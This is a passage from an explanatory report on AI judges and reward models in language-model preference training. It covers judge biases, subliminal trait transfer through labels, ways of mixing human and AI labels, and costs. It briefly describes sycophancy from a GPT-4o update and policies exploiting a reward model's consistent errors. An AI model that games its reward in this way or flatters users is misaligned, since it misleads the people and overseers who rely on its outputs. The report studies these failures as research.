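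In experiments that varied the amount of data, it took roughly 100,000 labels or more to remove most of the gap between Llama and Gemma, and that many did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 labels still differed strikingly, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

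These tests used one-word answers, so it is less clear how much the difference would affect the ranking of two ordinary paragraphs. The difference comes from the reward model's starting point, so it can also occur with human labels. But an AI judge is also a language model and may have inherited similar values from its own pretraining. Its labels could then reinforce the reward model's starting values, where human labels might have corrected them.

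### Traits passed on through labels that look neutral

A judge's preferences can sometimes reach a policy through text unrelated to them. This effect, called subliminal learning, was first found in ordinary imitation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the set-up introduced by Cloud and colleagues, who told a model that it loved cats, had it write number sequences, and removed anything that referred to cats. They then trained another copy of the same model on the numbers and tested whether it had picked up the preference.

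*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels alone could do this. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as the judge. For each sequence, the researchers calculated how much this instruction raised the probability the judge assigned to it. They labelled the sequence with the largest increase as the winner and the one with the smallest as the loser, then trained the neutral copy on these labels with DPO. For comparison, they trained another copy with winners and losers swapped.

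They then asked both trained models to choose a favourite animal. The model trained on the normal labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the swapped-label model did on 96% of questions for lions, 82% for cats and 52% for pandas, which is about chance.

This way of making labels was unusually sensitive because it isolated the effect of the judge's instruction. Magistrali and colleagues also tried a method closer to normal AI labelling, in which the judge saw two sequences and chose one. With the same instructed judge, the figures were 12% for lions, 0% for cats and 34% for pandas, so the labels no longer pushed the model in the intended direction. Results were mixed when the researchers also trained the judge to have the preference.

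Kim and Choi (2026) studied the same effect in reinforcement learning in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Small Llama and Qwen models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge built from the same model scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. They trained each model twice, with judges that preferred different animals, and measured the difference.

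They established that the preference transferred in 17 of 46 settings. Most effects were small. In those 17, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed between the paired models by roughly 2% to 18%. In two settings, they removed only the part of the reward on which the judges disagreed, and the transfer disappeared.

The judges' preferences showed up in trivial features of the text. Judges scoring invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and those scoring numbers favoured larger or smaller ones. This affected the trained model only if writing more of those strings happened to shift its own preference between the animals. Judges from another model family, or with 8 billion parameters, also had detectable preferences but favoured different strings. Kim and Choi did not establish transfer from any of these judges.

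They also tested judges instructed to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. By the end of training, they had established a transfer in six of twelve settings, but in two of those six the model had moved away from the judge's trait. Rudeness and harshness affected how the Qwen model described itself, changing its implied choices by at most about one percentage point.

These experiments show that checking text for signs of an unwanted trait cannot rule out its transmission. They are much weaker evidence of a danger in ordinary AI labelling, because the judges had artificial preferences and Kim and Choi's rewards measured how probable the text was instead of how good it was. The risk appears greatest when a model trains against a judge that is nearly a copy of itself.

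### Many developers using the same few judges

If several companies use the same AI judge, its mistakes can end up in all their models, whereas different human annotators would make some different mistakes. Switching to another company's judge may help less than expected, since Kohli's panel of nine judges was worth only about two independent votes.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, similarly argue that combining safety methods of any kind helps less when the methods tend to fail together. If each of ten safeguards fails 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, and nine of them add no protection. The same reasoning applies to a developer who trains a model with one judge, filters its answers with a second and tests it with a third.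 If all three share a blind spot, the same error can pass every check.

Shared judges could also make models more alike. If a judge favours one tone or one way of structuring an answer, every policy trained on its labels is rewarded for adopting it. The leakage experiment gives some indirect support for this, since each of the three students had picked up a recognisable style from its teacher. But the students learned from their teachers' text, which transmits style much more strongly than labels do, so the experiment does not show how much variety is lost when developers share only a judge.

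### Whether a consistent bias is easier to correct

Human labels are biased too, as the popularity of longer summaries and the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. But an AI judge is easier to test under controlled conditions. A developer can swap the order of two answers, lengthen one or reword the instructions, then run the same judge on thousands of pairs. Repeating these tests with a crowd of annotators would be slow and expensive, and some of the annotators would be different people.

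A developer who has measured a bias may be able to remove it. *DIAL* (2026) estimates each judge's order effect and combines the corrected verdicts with a limited number of human comparisons. Xia and colleagues have the AI judge relabel pairs that people have already labelled, then use the differences between the two sets of labels to correct the training loss.

A small number of human labels may be enough to reveal a large bias. In the example of answers A and B, the AI judge's figure is about three standard errors below the estimate from a hundred human labels, which is very unlikely to be chance. Smaller biases take many more labels to detect. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 2,400 human labels, and a bias of two percentage points would then be barely detectable.

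A developer also has to know which biases to look for. Swapping the order of two answers reveals position bias but not a preference for agency words. A correction that works for chatbot answers may also fail for summaries, as Claude Haiku 4.5's results suggest. Norman and colleagues add that companies sometimes update the models they host without announcing it, so bias measurements can go out of date.

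A judge's effort may also vary by subject. A judge that labels a few topics carelessly could still score well on a developer's test pairs if few of those pairs cover those topics.

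## How can human and AI labels be combined?

Human labels can reveal an AI judge's bias and help remove it. Putting both kinds of label into one dataset has not worked well so far. Developers have had better results by choosing which pairs people label, by showing human verdicts to the judge as examples, and by measuring the judge's error and subtracting it.

The main reason to combine human and AI labels is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that labeling a pair of Reddit summaries cost $0.06 with AI and $0.67 with a human. The AI estimate covers two passes through GPT-4, one for each order of the summaries, with a prompt of 830 tokens and a rationale of 61 tokens. The human estimate is what Google Cloud then charged for a person to read and classify about 304 words. It excludes the cost of training annotators or hiring experts, so the real gap may have been wider.

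### Pooling the labels

Lee and colleagues tried the simplest combination, pooling human and AI labels, on summaries. They generated summaries with the starting model and with a policy trained on human labels, used PaLM 2 Large to provide the AI labels, and trained one reward model on the human-labelled and AI-labelled data together. People preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. After correction for length, the figures were 61% and 67%. When the two policies were compared directly, people preferred the pooled one 48% of the time. These results give no sign that pooling helped, though it may not have hurt.

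This was a hard test for AI labels, because the researchers already had 92,000 human comparisons. The judge's labels added little when they matched the human ones, and when they didn't, the reward model learned something in between. Lee and colleagues suggest two set-ups that might do better, but tried neither. A developer could collect far more AI labels than human ones, or train a policy on AI labels first and then refine it with human comparisons of its answers.

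Pooling preference data on a larger scale has also given disappointing results. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained one reward model on each of the popular public preference datasets and another on all of them together. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 69.4 for the best single dataset. In early experiments, a reward model trained on conflicting preferences also tended to rely on irrelevant features such as formatting. Constitutional AI reduced such conflicts by using human labels only for helpfulness and AI labels only for harmlessness.

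### Sending each pair to a person or a judge

If people and AI judges make different mistakes, it may be better to choose a labeller for each pair. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called HyPER (Hybrid Preference routER). It learns from past experiments which pairs are worth sending to a person.

The researchers first built MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs in which every pair has both human labels and a label from GPT-4. The prompts came from a variety of open collections, and the human labels from crowd workers hired through the platform Prolific. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, a blog post about the project, describes how the router works:

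1. **Try different mixtures.** The researchers take the human label for some pairs and GPT-4's label for the others, train a reward model on the mixture, and record its score on RewardBench. They repeat this with many mixtures.
2. **Describe each mixture by counts.** They count how many of the pairs sent to people have a given characteristic, such as a long prompt or two very similar answers.
3. **Predict the score.** They fit a quadratic regression that predicts the RewardBench score from these counts.
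4. **Search for a better mixture.** They simulate new mixtures, predict the score of each, and choose the best. This is cheap because it involves no further reward model training.

The regression is quadratic so that the value of human labels can level off. Suppose that having people label x thousand pairs of one kind changes the predicted score by 2x − 0.4x². The gain peaks at 2.5 points when x is 2.5 and falls to zero when x is 5. With a linear formula, the best choice would be to have people label either every pair of that kind or none.

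On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels beat the fully human dataset. Miranda and colleagues report that the chosen mixtures improved RewardBench scores by 7–13% over either source alone. The router also worked with other base models and on datasets it had not learned from, including HelpSteer2. When the researchers used the reward models for best-of-N sampling on other benchmarks, the gain was 2–3%.

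Human labels helped most on prompts that raised a moderate safety concern or combined a moderate number of goals and constraints. Miranda suggests that GPT-4 could already handle simple prompts, while the most complex ones may have been at least as hard for crowd workers as for GPT-4. If so, the pattern depends on who the human labelers are, and experts might be worth their cost on the complex prompts that the router did not send to crowd workers.

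The 37% figure overstates the saving, at least for the first dataset. To train the router, the researchers needed both human and AI labels for every MultiPref pair and had to train many reward models. A developer would save money only by reusing the router on later data. The router was also trained to raise RewardBench scores, which may not match what people want. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that reward models whose RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to more than 90 did not consistently improve on other tests. The smaller gain in best-of-N sampling is therefore the more cautious estimate of what routing adds.

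People can also focus on labels that are probably wrong. In *ACT as Human* (2025), an AI model labels the data, a critic model looks for likely mistakes, and people relabel the items it flags. If the AI model is 80% accurate and the critic is perfect, people need to relabel only 20% of the data. Real critics miss some mistakes, so the study recommends having people relabel more data than the error rate alone implies. Adding a 10% buffer nearly closed the remaining gap in downstream performance on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

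These were ordinary labelling tasks, not preference comparisons. An error rate is harder to define for preferences, because a judge's label that differs from one annotator's may match what a different group of people prefers. A critic may also have the same systematic errors as the judge and so fail to catch them.

### Showing human verdicts to the judge

HyPER is a method for deciding when to use the judge, without changing the judge itself. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how to improve the judge's labels by giving it human verdicts on similar pairs. The researchers collected 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used a small team of annotators to find the ones worth keeping. More than 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by language models, and many of the original labels also came from AI.

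#### Stage one: people and judges together

The first stage covered about a million pairs. Language models first recorded each pair's task type, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was and what a user would want from a good answer. They also wrote a short labelling guideline for each pair.

Human annotators then checked some of the pairs, editing the descriptions when needed. They had to check factual claims with a search engine, and they had a language model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers called the resulting labels gold and the AI judges' labels silver.

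They then repeated three steps over eight rounds.

1. **Find the reward model's weak spots.** They trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
2. **Fetch similar pairs.** For each gold pair, they looked for unchecked pairs with a similar conversation and description. If the reward model had preferred the wrong answer, they fetched eight. If it had preferred the right one with probability p, they fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A hesitant 60% therefore brought in four more pairs, and a confident 95% only one.
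3. **Label them with human examples.** For each new pair, they retrieved up to eight similar gold pairs and put them in the judges' prompt with the human verdicts. Several language models then judged the pair, each more than once and with the answers in random order, and the researchers combined their votes.

People also labelled more pairs in each round, so both the test and the supply of examples kept growing.

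#### Stage two: automatic filtering

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. The best reward model from stage one checked each existing label, and the researchers kept the pair without further checks if the model gave its label a probability above 50%. Otherwise the judges decided, again with gold examples in their prompt.

The researchers also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs. The second filter kept a pair only if its existing label agreed with that model and with either the judges or the best reward model from stage one. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without new descriptions or labels. Together, the two stages reduced the 40 million pairs to 26 million.

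An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The researchers then took pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, swapped the winner and loser, and added them to the training data. The average rose to 88.6, which suggests many of the discarded labels were backwards. However, the researchers had no budget to check the discarded pairs by hand, and they say some of the swapped labels may be wrong too.

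This kind of filter can miss a bias that the original labels and the reward models share. If both are biased towards a confident tone, for example, the reward models will agree with the label and no judge will look at the pair.

#### Which parts mattered

The researchers tested the main components on a single round of stage one because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. They added pairs to the starting data and measured the change in average benchmark score. Filtering the pairs with AI judges alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by human annotators raised it 2.3 points above the starting model. Giving the judges similar human-labelled examples raised the score 0.9 points above unaided AI labelling, recovering part of the benefit of human labels at little extra cost.

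A further experiment varied what the annotators had to work with:

| Annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also the AI-written description and guideline | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and the full protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each condition. The researchers had checked that the three sets were about equally useful, but reward models trained on them differed by up to 0.6 points. Differences between the sets could therefore explain the gain of 0.4, but not the gain of 3.2.

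Unaided people therefore did barely better than AI judges alone. HelpSteer3 had banned annotators from using language models, to keep its labels purely human, whereas the most valuable human labels in this project came from people who used AI tools under strict rules. The same rules may explain why the labels worked so well as examples, since the judges followed almost the same written guidelines as the annotators.

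The researchers also relabeled the gold pairs using several methods. AI judges guided by retrieved human examples matched the gold labels on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people without AI tools. These results don't show that the guided judges understood people better than people do, because the gold labels came from annotators who used AI tools and followed particular guidelines, and the judges had examples of those annotators' decisions to copy.

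More data helped only after filtering. In an earlier, 16-million-pair version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the starting data produced no improvement. With filtering, scores kept rising as the dataset grew. Training on 290,000 filtered pairs, or 1.8% of that version, was enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter one.

These results may underestimate what newer judges can do alone. The researchers say cost kept them from using the latest reasoning models for automatic filtering at scale. They also prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded pairs that an annotator could not decide on. Their method is therefore best suited to preferences that most people share, and they acknowledge it may miss those of minorities.

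### Measuring the judge's error and subtracting it

Examples may make a judge more accurate, but its remaining errors won't necessarily cancel out. A statistical correction assumes the judge is biased and uses human labels to estimate the size of that bias.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer model A's answers to model B's. An AI judge compares a very large number of pairs and picks A 45% of the time. People label 400 of those pairs, chosen at random, and pick A 60% of the time. On the same 400 pairs, the judge picks A 46% of the time, so it understates A's share by 14 percentage points. The corrected estimate is

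0.45 − (0.46 − 0.60) = 0.59

The developer could also have ignored the judge and used the human figure of 0.60, so the correction is worthwhile only if it gives a more precise estimate. That depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual pairs. With 400 human labels alone, the standard error is 0.0245. If the judge and the people disagree on 24% of the pairs, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 0.0235, about what 436 human labels would give. If they disagree on 16%, the standard error falls to 0.0187, equivalent to 684 human labels.

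The simple correction therefore saves many human labels only when the judge is good. In this example, it becomes worse than ignoring the judge once the judge and the human labels disagree on more than about 26% of pairs. Disagreement this large is common. For example, PaLM 2 Large differed from the human label on roughly 30% of the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs described earlier.

A developer can reduce this problem by giving the judge less weight. Even a mediocre judge can then add some information. For example, averaging the corrected estimate with the plain human estimate gives 0.595. The standard error is then 0.0205 if the judge and the people disagree on 24% of pairs, and 0.0179 if they disagree on 16%.

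#### Correcting the training loss

Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to DPO, which trains a policy directly on preference labels. Their method needs a set of pairs with labels from both people and the judge. The corrected loss is

corrected loss = average loss with the judge's labels, over all AI-labelled pairs − average of (loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label), over the shared pairs

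If the judge and the person agree on a shared pair, the two losses in the brackets cancel. Suppose the person chose A and the judge chose B, while the model in training scores A 0.8 higher. As calculated earlier, the loss is 1.17 with the judge's label and 0.37 with the person's, so this pair contributes 0.80 to the estimated error. Subtracting that error means the training loss falls as A's lead widens, which offsets the effect of similar mistakes in the AI-labelled data.

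The same subtraction should work for a separate reward model, because DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry loss. In either case, a flexible model could keep lowering the corrected loss by memorising the disputed pairs and continually widening their score gaps. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by assuming that scores are bounded and the policy's complexity is limited.

The formula above assumes that the same model wrote the answers in both sets. If different models wrote them, Xia and colleagues weight each shared pair by the probability that the model behind the AI-labelled set would produce its answers, divided by the probability that the other model would. These weights can become extreme with long answers. If one model gives every token in a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the other does, the ratio for the whole answer exceeds 17,000. A few pairs could then dominate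 the correction. Having people label a random sample of the AI-labelled pairs avoids the problem, since every weight is then 1.

#### How well it worked

In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues imitated a poor judge by randomly flipping 40% of the labels in a dataset. They then restored the correct labels for a random 20% of pairs and trained small policies in three ways: on the pooled labels, with the corrected loss, and on the original dataset with all labels correct. In another test, they used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge and a 30-billion-parameter one in place of people. The table gives win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

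| Task | Starting model | Pooled labels | Corrected loss | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small Qwen judge | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered most of what pooling had lost. The figures for summaries and dialogue come from nearly deterministic sampling. With more random sampling, the corrected policies beat policies trained on entirely correct labels by 1.8 points on summaries and 0.2 points on dialogue, but trailed them by 4.7 points in the test with the small Qwen judge.

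The first three rows are weaker evidence about AI bias than they appear, because the labels were flipped at random and not in favour of any feature, such as length or tone. The Qwen judge made real mistakes, but the larger Qwen model both supplied the "human" labels and scored the finished policies, so that test used no human preferences.

The experiments show that correcting the AI labels is much better than pooling them with the correct ones, but not that using them is better than leaving them out, because no comparison includes a policy trained on the correct 20% of labels alone. The judges disagreed with the reference labels on about 40% of pairs. At that rate, the simple correction in the 400-pair example would be less precise than human labels alone. Training a policy is more complicated than estimating one percentage, though, and the AI-labelled pairs may help by covering more prompts.

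Xia and colleagues also developed a version that does not use the Bradley–Terry model. During training, the judge compares the policy's new answers with those of the starting model, and the method subtracts the judge's estimated error from the resulting win rate. In the summary experiment, this raised the final win rate from 66.2% with pooled labels to 71.7%. Giving the human labels extra weight raised it to 77.6%, compared with 85.3% when all labels were correct. The extra weight has much the same effect as the averaging in the 400-pair example, and such a large gain makes sense when the judge is so unreliable.

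*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which is about ranking models, takes a related approach. A statistical model predicts human preferences from features of the prompt and the judge's prediction. It learns to use the judge's prediction if the judge is reliable and to ignore it otherwise.

### Dividing a fixed budget

None of these methods specifies how much to spend on each kind of label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* adds up the costs of human labels, AI labels guided by human examples, and automatic checks, using illustrative prices of $0.50, $0.05 and $0.01 per pair. For a budget of $50,000, it suggests 50,000 human labels, 500,000 guided AI labels and several million automatic checks, but the first two alone would use the whole budget. At the same prices, $50,000 could buy 50,000 human labels, 250,000 guided AI labels and 1.25 million automatic checks. The researchers recommend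 stopping when another million filtered pairs raises the average benchmark score by less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points.

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, derive a rule for a similar choice. In their set-up, two AI models each guess a quantity, such as how polite a message is. The developer can pay a person to give the true value, or pay less to learn only which guess is closer. The rule compares how much each kind of label adds to the AI guesses, which are free:

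buy some comparisons if (price of a true value / price of a comparison) > (information from a true value / information from a comparison)

If a true value adds five times as much information as a comparison, the labels should include comparisons whenever a true value costs more than five times as much. But when true values contain information that comparisons lack, comparisons cannot replace them entirely, because the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of true values approaches zero.

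Dong and colleagues tested their method by estimating how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe" in 5,512 online requests that people had scored for politeness. GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model supplied the guesses. For the same budget, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than buying only true scores, and the intervals still contained the right answer about 90% of the time, as intended. Choosing which requests to label narrowed the intervals further. However, the researchers computed the comparisons from the human scores, so the comparisons had none of the mistakes that real annotators would make. They also estimated a statistic and did not train a reward model. A developer faces a similar decision when choosing between an expert's careful verdict and a crowd worker's quick comparison, but the method has not been tested on that choice.

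*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* uses an AI judge's predictions to set each pair's probability of being labeled by a person, then selects pairs at random using those probabilities. Because a developer knows each pair's chance of selection, they can reweight the human labels to represent the whole dataset. If people labeled only the pairs where the judge seemed unsure, their labels would give a distorted estimate of the judge's overall error.

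The same budget must also cover demonstrations, which matter because imitating good answers can achieve much of what preference training does. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studied how to divide annotation between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Many splits came within 2–10% of the best result. The range of good splits widened as models grew, and splits that worked for small models also worked for large ones. A developer can therefore find a reasonable split by experimenting on a small model, and a somewhat worse split should reduce performance only slightly.

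### How few human labels are enough

HyPER uses human labels for 37% of MultiPref, or roughly 3,700 pairs. This number depends on the assumptions that the developer already has a trained router, that the new data resembles MultiPref, and that a higher RewardBench score means a better reward model. Without a router, the developer first has to collect human labels for thousands of pairs that an AI judge could have labelled.

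The Skywork project used more human labels, but they made up a much smaller share of its data. The researchers put the total at fewer than 500,000. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That is around 100,000 labels, or 0.4% of the final 26 million pairs. At their estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per label, 100,000 labels would cost $10,000 to $70,000. They advise others to collect on the order of 100,000. Such a small share can work only if human judgments also hold for similar pairs, and if the annotators have good tools and mostly face questions with a clear answer.

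To estimate a single win rate, statistical correction can start with a few hundred human labels. Training a policy takes more, because the judge's error may differ between subjects and kinds of answer, and a sample of 400 may contain only a handful of pairs from each. Xia and colleagues used human labels, or a substitute for them, on 20% of their pairs. The correction assumes that the pairs labelled by both humans and the judge represent the rest of the data, and that the human labels are right. It moves the result towards the preferences of the people who supplied those labels, so a few hundred unrepresentative annotators could shift the training of a policy on millions of pairs.

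## How does a reward model make training signal a matter of compute?

A developer pays for each preference label once, but a reward model trained on the labels can score as many new answers as the developer has computing power to process. Once the reward model is good enough, getting more training signal requires more computing time but no more annotation.

The reward model produces the extra scores by applying what it learned from the labels and its pretraining to answers that no annotator has seen. The scores therefore contain no new human judgements, and they are worth training on only under certain conditions.

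### When more scores help

The reward model has to stay accurate as reinforcement learning changes the policy's answers, even though it was trained on labeled answers from an earlier version of the policy or from other models.

The reward model also has to avoid consistent errors, such as a preference for a confident tone, because a policy can learn to exploit them. Random errors mainly slow learning down.

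Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, derive an approximate formula that covers both conditions:

change in quality ≈ η × average of (expert's score × advantage)

The average is over answers sampled from the current policy. The expert's score stands for an answer's true quality. The advantage is the reward model's score for the answer minus its average score for answers to the same prompt, and η is the training step size.

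Suppose the policy writes four answers that an expert would score 70, 60, 50 and 40. The reward model scores them 8, 5, 6 and 5, and subtracting the mean of 6 gives advantages of 2, −1, 0 and −1. Multiplying each advantage by the expert's score and adding the products gives 40. The sum is positive, so a training step makes the answers better. Later, the policy picks up a habit that the reward model overrates, and the habit is strongest in the worst answer. If the reward model now scores the four answers 5, 6, 5 and 8, the sum is −40, and further training makes the answers worse.

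The formula describes one small step and is not fully reliable. In some of Ye and Benton's training runs, the expert's score fell even though the reward model still agreed with the expert more than half the time. They also found that agreement declines as training goes on, so a developer who trains for longer has to keep checking the agreement or risk over-optimisation.

### What labels and scores cost

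Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a human comparison costs $0.67, so 100,000 comparisons would cost $67,000. A long training run might have 5,000 steps, each with 250 prompts and eight answers per prompt. That makes 10 million answers, or 5 million pairs, and having people compare those pairs would cost $3.35 million.

The first two rows of this table use Lee and colleagues' 2023 prices. The others are illustrations with round numbers:

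| Who or what compares the answers | Price per comparison | 100,000 comparisons | 5 million comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker, 2023 | $0.67 | $67,000 | $3.35 million |
| GPT-4, 2023 | $0.06 | $6,000 | $300,000 |
| Expert | $25 | $2.5 million | $125 million |
| AI judge, short rationale | $0.0023 | $230 | $11,400 |
| AI judge, long reasoning | $0.042 | $4,200 | $208,000 |
| Reward model | $0.00007 | $7 | $330 |

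The expert earns $100 an hour and takes 15 minutes. The AI judge costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, and it reads each pair in both orders. With a short rationale, it reads and writes as many tokens as in Lee's estimate. With long reasoning, it writes 4,000 tokens each time, which raises the price most of the way to GPT-4's in 2023.

The reward model in the last row has 8 billion parameters and reads 1,000 tokens per answer. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, so one score takes about 16 trillion operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second can do this in about 0.04 seconds, and it rents for $3 an hour.

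With 100,000 crowd-worker labels and a reward model, scoring the whole run costs about $67,300, roughly a fiftieth of what human comparisons would cost throughout. The ratio is the same with experts, because the labels account for nearly all the cost in both cases. Doubling the length of the run adds only $330 for scoring, although the developer also has to pay to generate the extra answers and update the policy.

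Time limits human labeling as much as money does. Five million expert comparisons would take 1.25 million hours, or more than 600 years of full-time work for one person, and the policy cannot take its next training step until the scores for the current step are ready.

### More preferences and larger reward models

One way to spend compute is to train a larger reward model on more preferences. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes on internet forums as a source of human preferences that nobody had to commission. For each post, they picked two replies and treated the one with more net upvotes as preferred.

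They first trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. It scored 84.4% on RewardBench with pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. Training only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board gave 83.3%, so a lot of what the model learned from mathematical answers carried over to other subjects.

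They then trained Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, and tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets. The results depended on the kind of test:

- **Adversarial tests** contain answers with planted errors, or polished answers that miss the question. The loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- **Objective tests** have a correct answer, as in mathematics, coding and science. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.
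- **Subjective tests** record which answer people or GPT-4 liked better. The loss soon levelled off or rose, whatever the size of the model.

Style is part of the explanation. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of pairs in which voters preferred the longer reply, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then rose on the pairs where the shorter reply won and held steady on the others, so the model was relying less on length. This hurt its scores on tests whose judges like long answers.

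When Wang, Lin and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three subjective tests, but more training data still did not help. They suspect that forum voters and the tests' judges disagree about more than length and formatting. If so, more votes from the same forum would only show more precisely what its users like.

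Forum votes also make a useful starting point for training on ordinary labels. The researchers fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models on purpose-made datasets, with and without forum training first:

| Purpose-made labels | Code, without forum votes | Code, with forum votes | Human preferences, without forum votes | Human preferences, with forum votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 60.8% | 69.3% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
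| 800,000 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

Training on forum votes helped most when purpose-made labels were scarce, but 15 million votes and 7,000 labels still did worse than 800,000 labels alone. The source of the extra data also matters, since the Skywork project gained nothing from adding 12 million uncurated pairs.

### Longer and repeated judging

A standard reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so scoring it again adds nothing. A generative reward model writes out a judgement before it gives a score. Developers can use more compute on each score by letting the model write for longer, or by sampling several judgements and combining them.

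*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model built from Google's Gemma 2 27B. For each prompt, the model writes principles for judging the answers, criticises each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. The principles differ between samples, so sampling the model repeatedly judges the answers by different criteria. The developer adds up each answer's scores across samples, which also reduces ties.

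The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on existing preference data. A judgement earned a reward of 1 if it gave the labelled best answer the highest score, and −1 otherwise. They also trained a second reward model to recognise bad judgements, and used it to discard half of the samples before adding up the scores. These are average scores on four benchmarks:

| Judgements per question | Simpler judge, same base model | DeepSeek-GRM | DeepSeek-GRM with filter |
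|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.0 | 67.9 | |
| 8 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Repeated judgements helped DeepSeek-GRM much more than the simpler judge, but the gains soon shrank. Going from one judgement to eight added 2.7 points, and going from eight to 32 added 0.4. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model built from the same base averaged 68.6. On questions with a checkable answer, the standard model scored 66.7, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 63.2 with 32 filtered judgements. DeepSeek-GRM's overall lead came largely from a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, where the standard model did badly.

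On RewardBench, 32 judgements from the 27-billion-parameter model matched the performance of one from a 671-billion-parameter version. The smaller model needs much less memory, but its 32 judgements take roughly 23 times as much computation if all the judgements are equally long, because the larger model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

Liu and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, on 300 of the RewardBench questions. It did worse than a 236-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned for judging, but R1 had not had that training. They concluded that long reasoning does not help much. Two other projects from 2025 got better results with models trained specifically to reason about which answer is better.

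*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes judges that reason at length before choosing between two answers. With 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored 91.2% overall on RewardBench, compared with 90.4% for a model trained on the same data to choose immediately. The reasoning judge was much more accurate on mathematics and coding questions (98.3% compared with 90.9%) but less accurate on chat, including the harder chat questions (81.1% compared with 85.1%).

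Allowing the judge more tokens for thinking raised accuracy at all three model sizes tested. Adding more comparisons helped less. With eight answers to a mathematics problem, a knockout tournament of seven comparisons led to the right answer 90.0% of the time. Comparing every pair of answers took 28 comparisons and gave 90.3%, and judging each pair eight times took 224 judgements and gave 90.5%.

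In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a judge that sorts each prompt into one of two types. For mathematics, coding and similar problems, the judge works out its own solution before comparing the answers. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric. They first trained the judge to imitate about 9,000 judgements written by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning on preference labels.

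The judge's average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 73.9% with 7 billion parameters to 81.2% with 32 billion. It also rose as the limit on the judge's output increased from 512 tokens to 8,192. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 77.4% when trained to give only a verdict, without reasoning. Most of that gap came from a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, where reasoning raised accuracy from 65.9% to 73.0%.

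The two projects therefore disagree about how much reasoning helps outside mathematics and coding. They use different benchmarks, and only Chen's judge writes a rubric for chat. So far, the evidence that reasoning helps is stronger for problems a judge can work through than for questions of taste.

### Asking a judge during training

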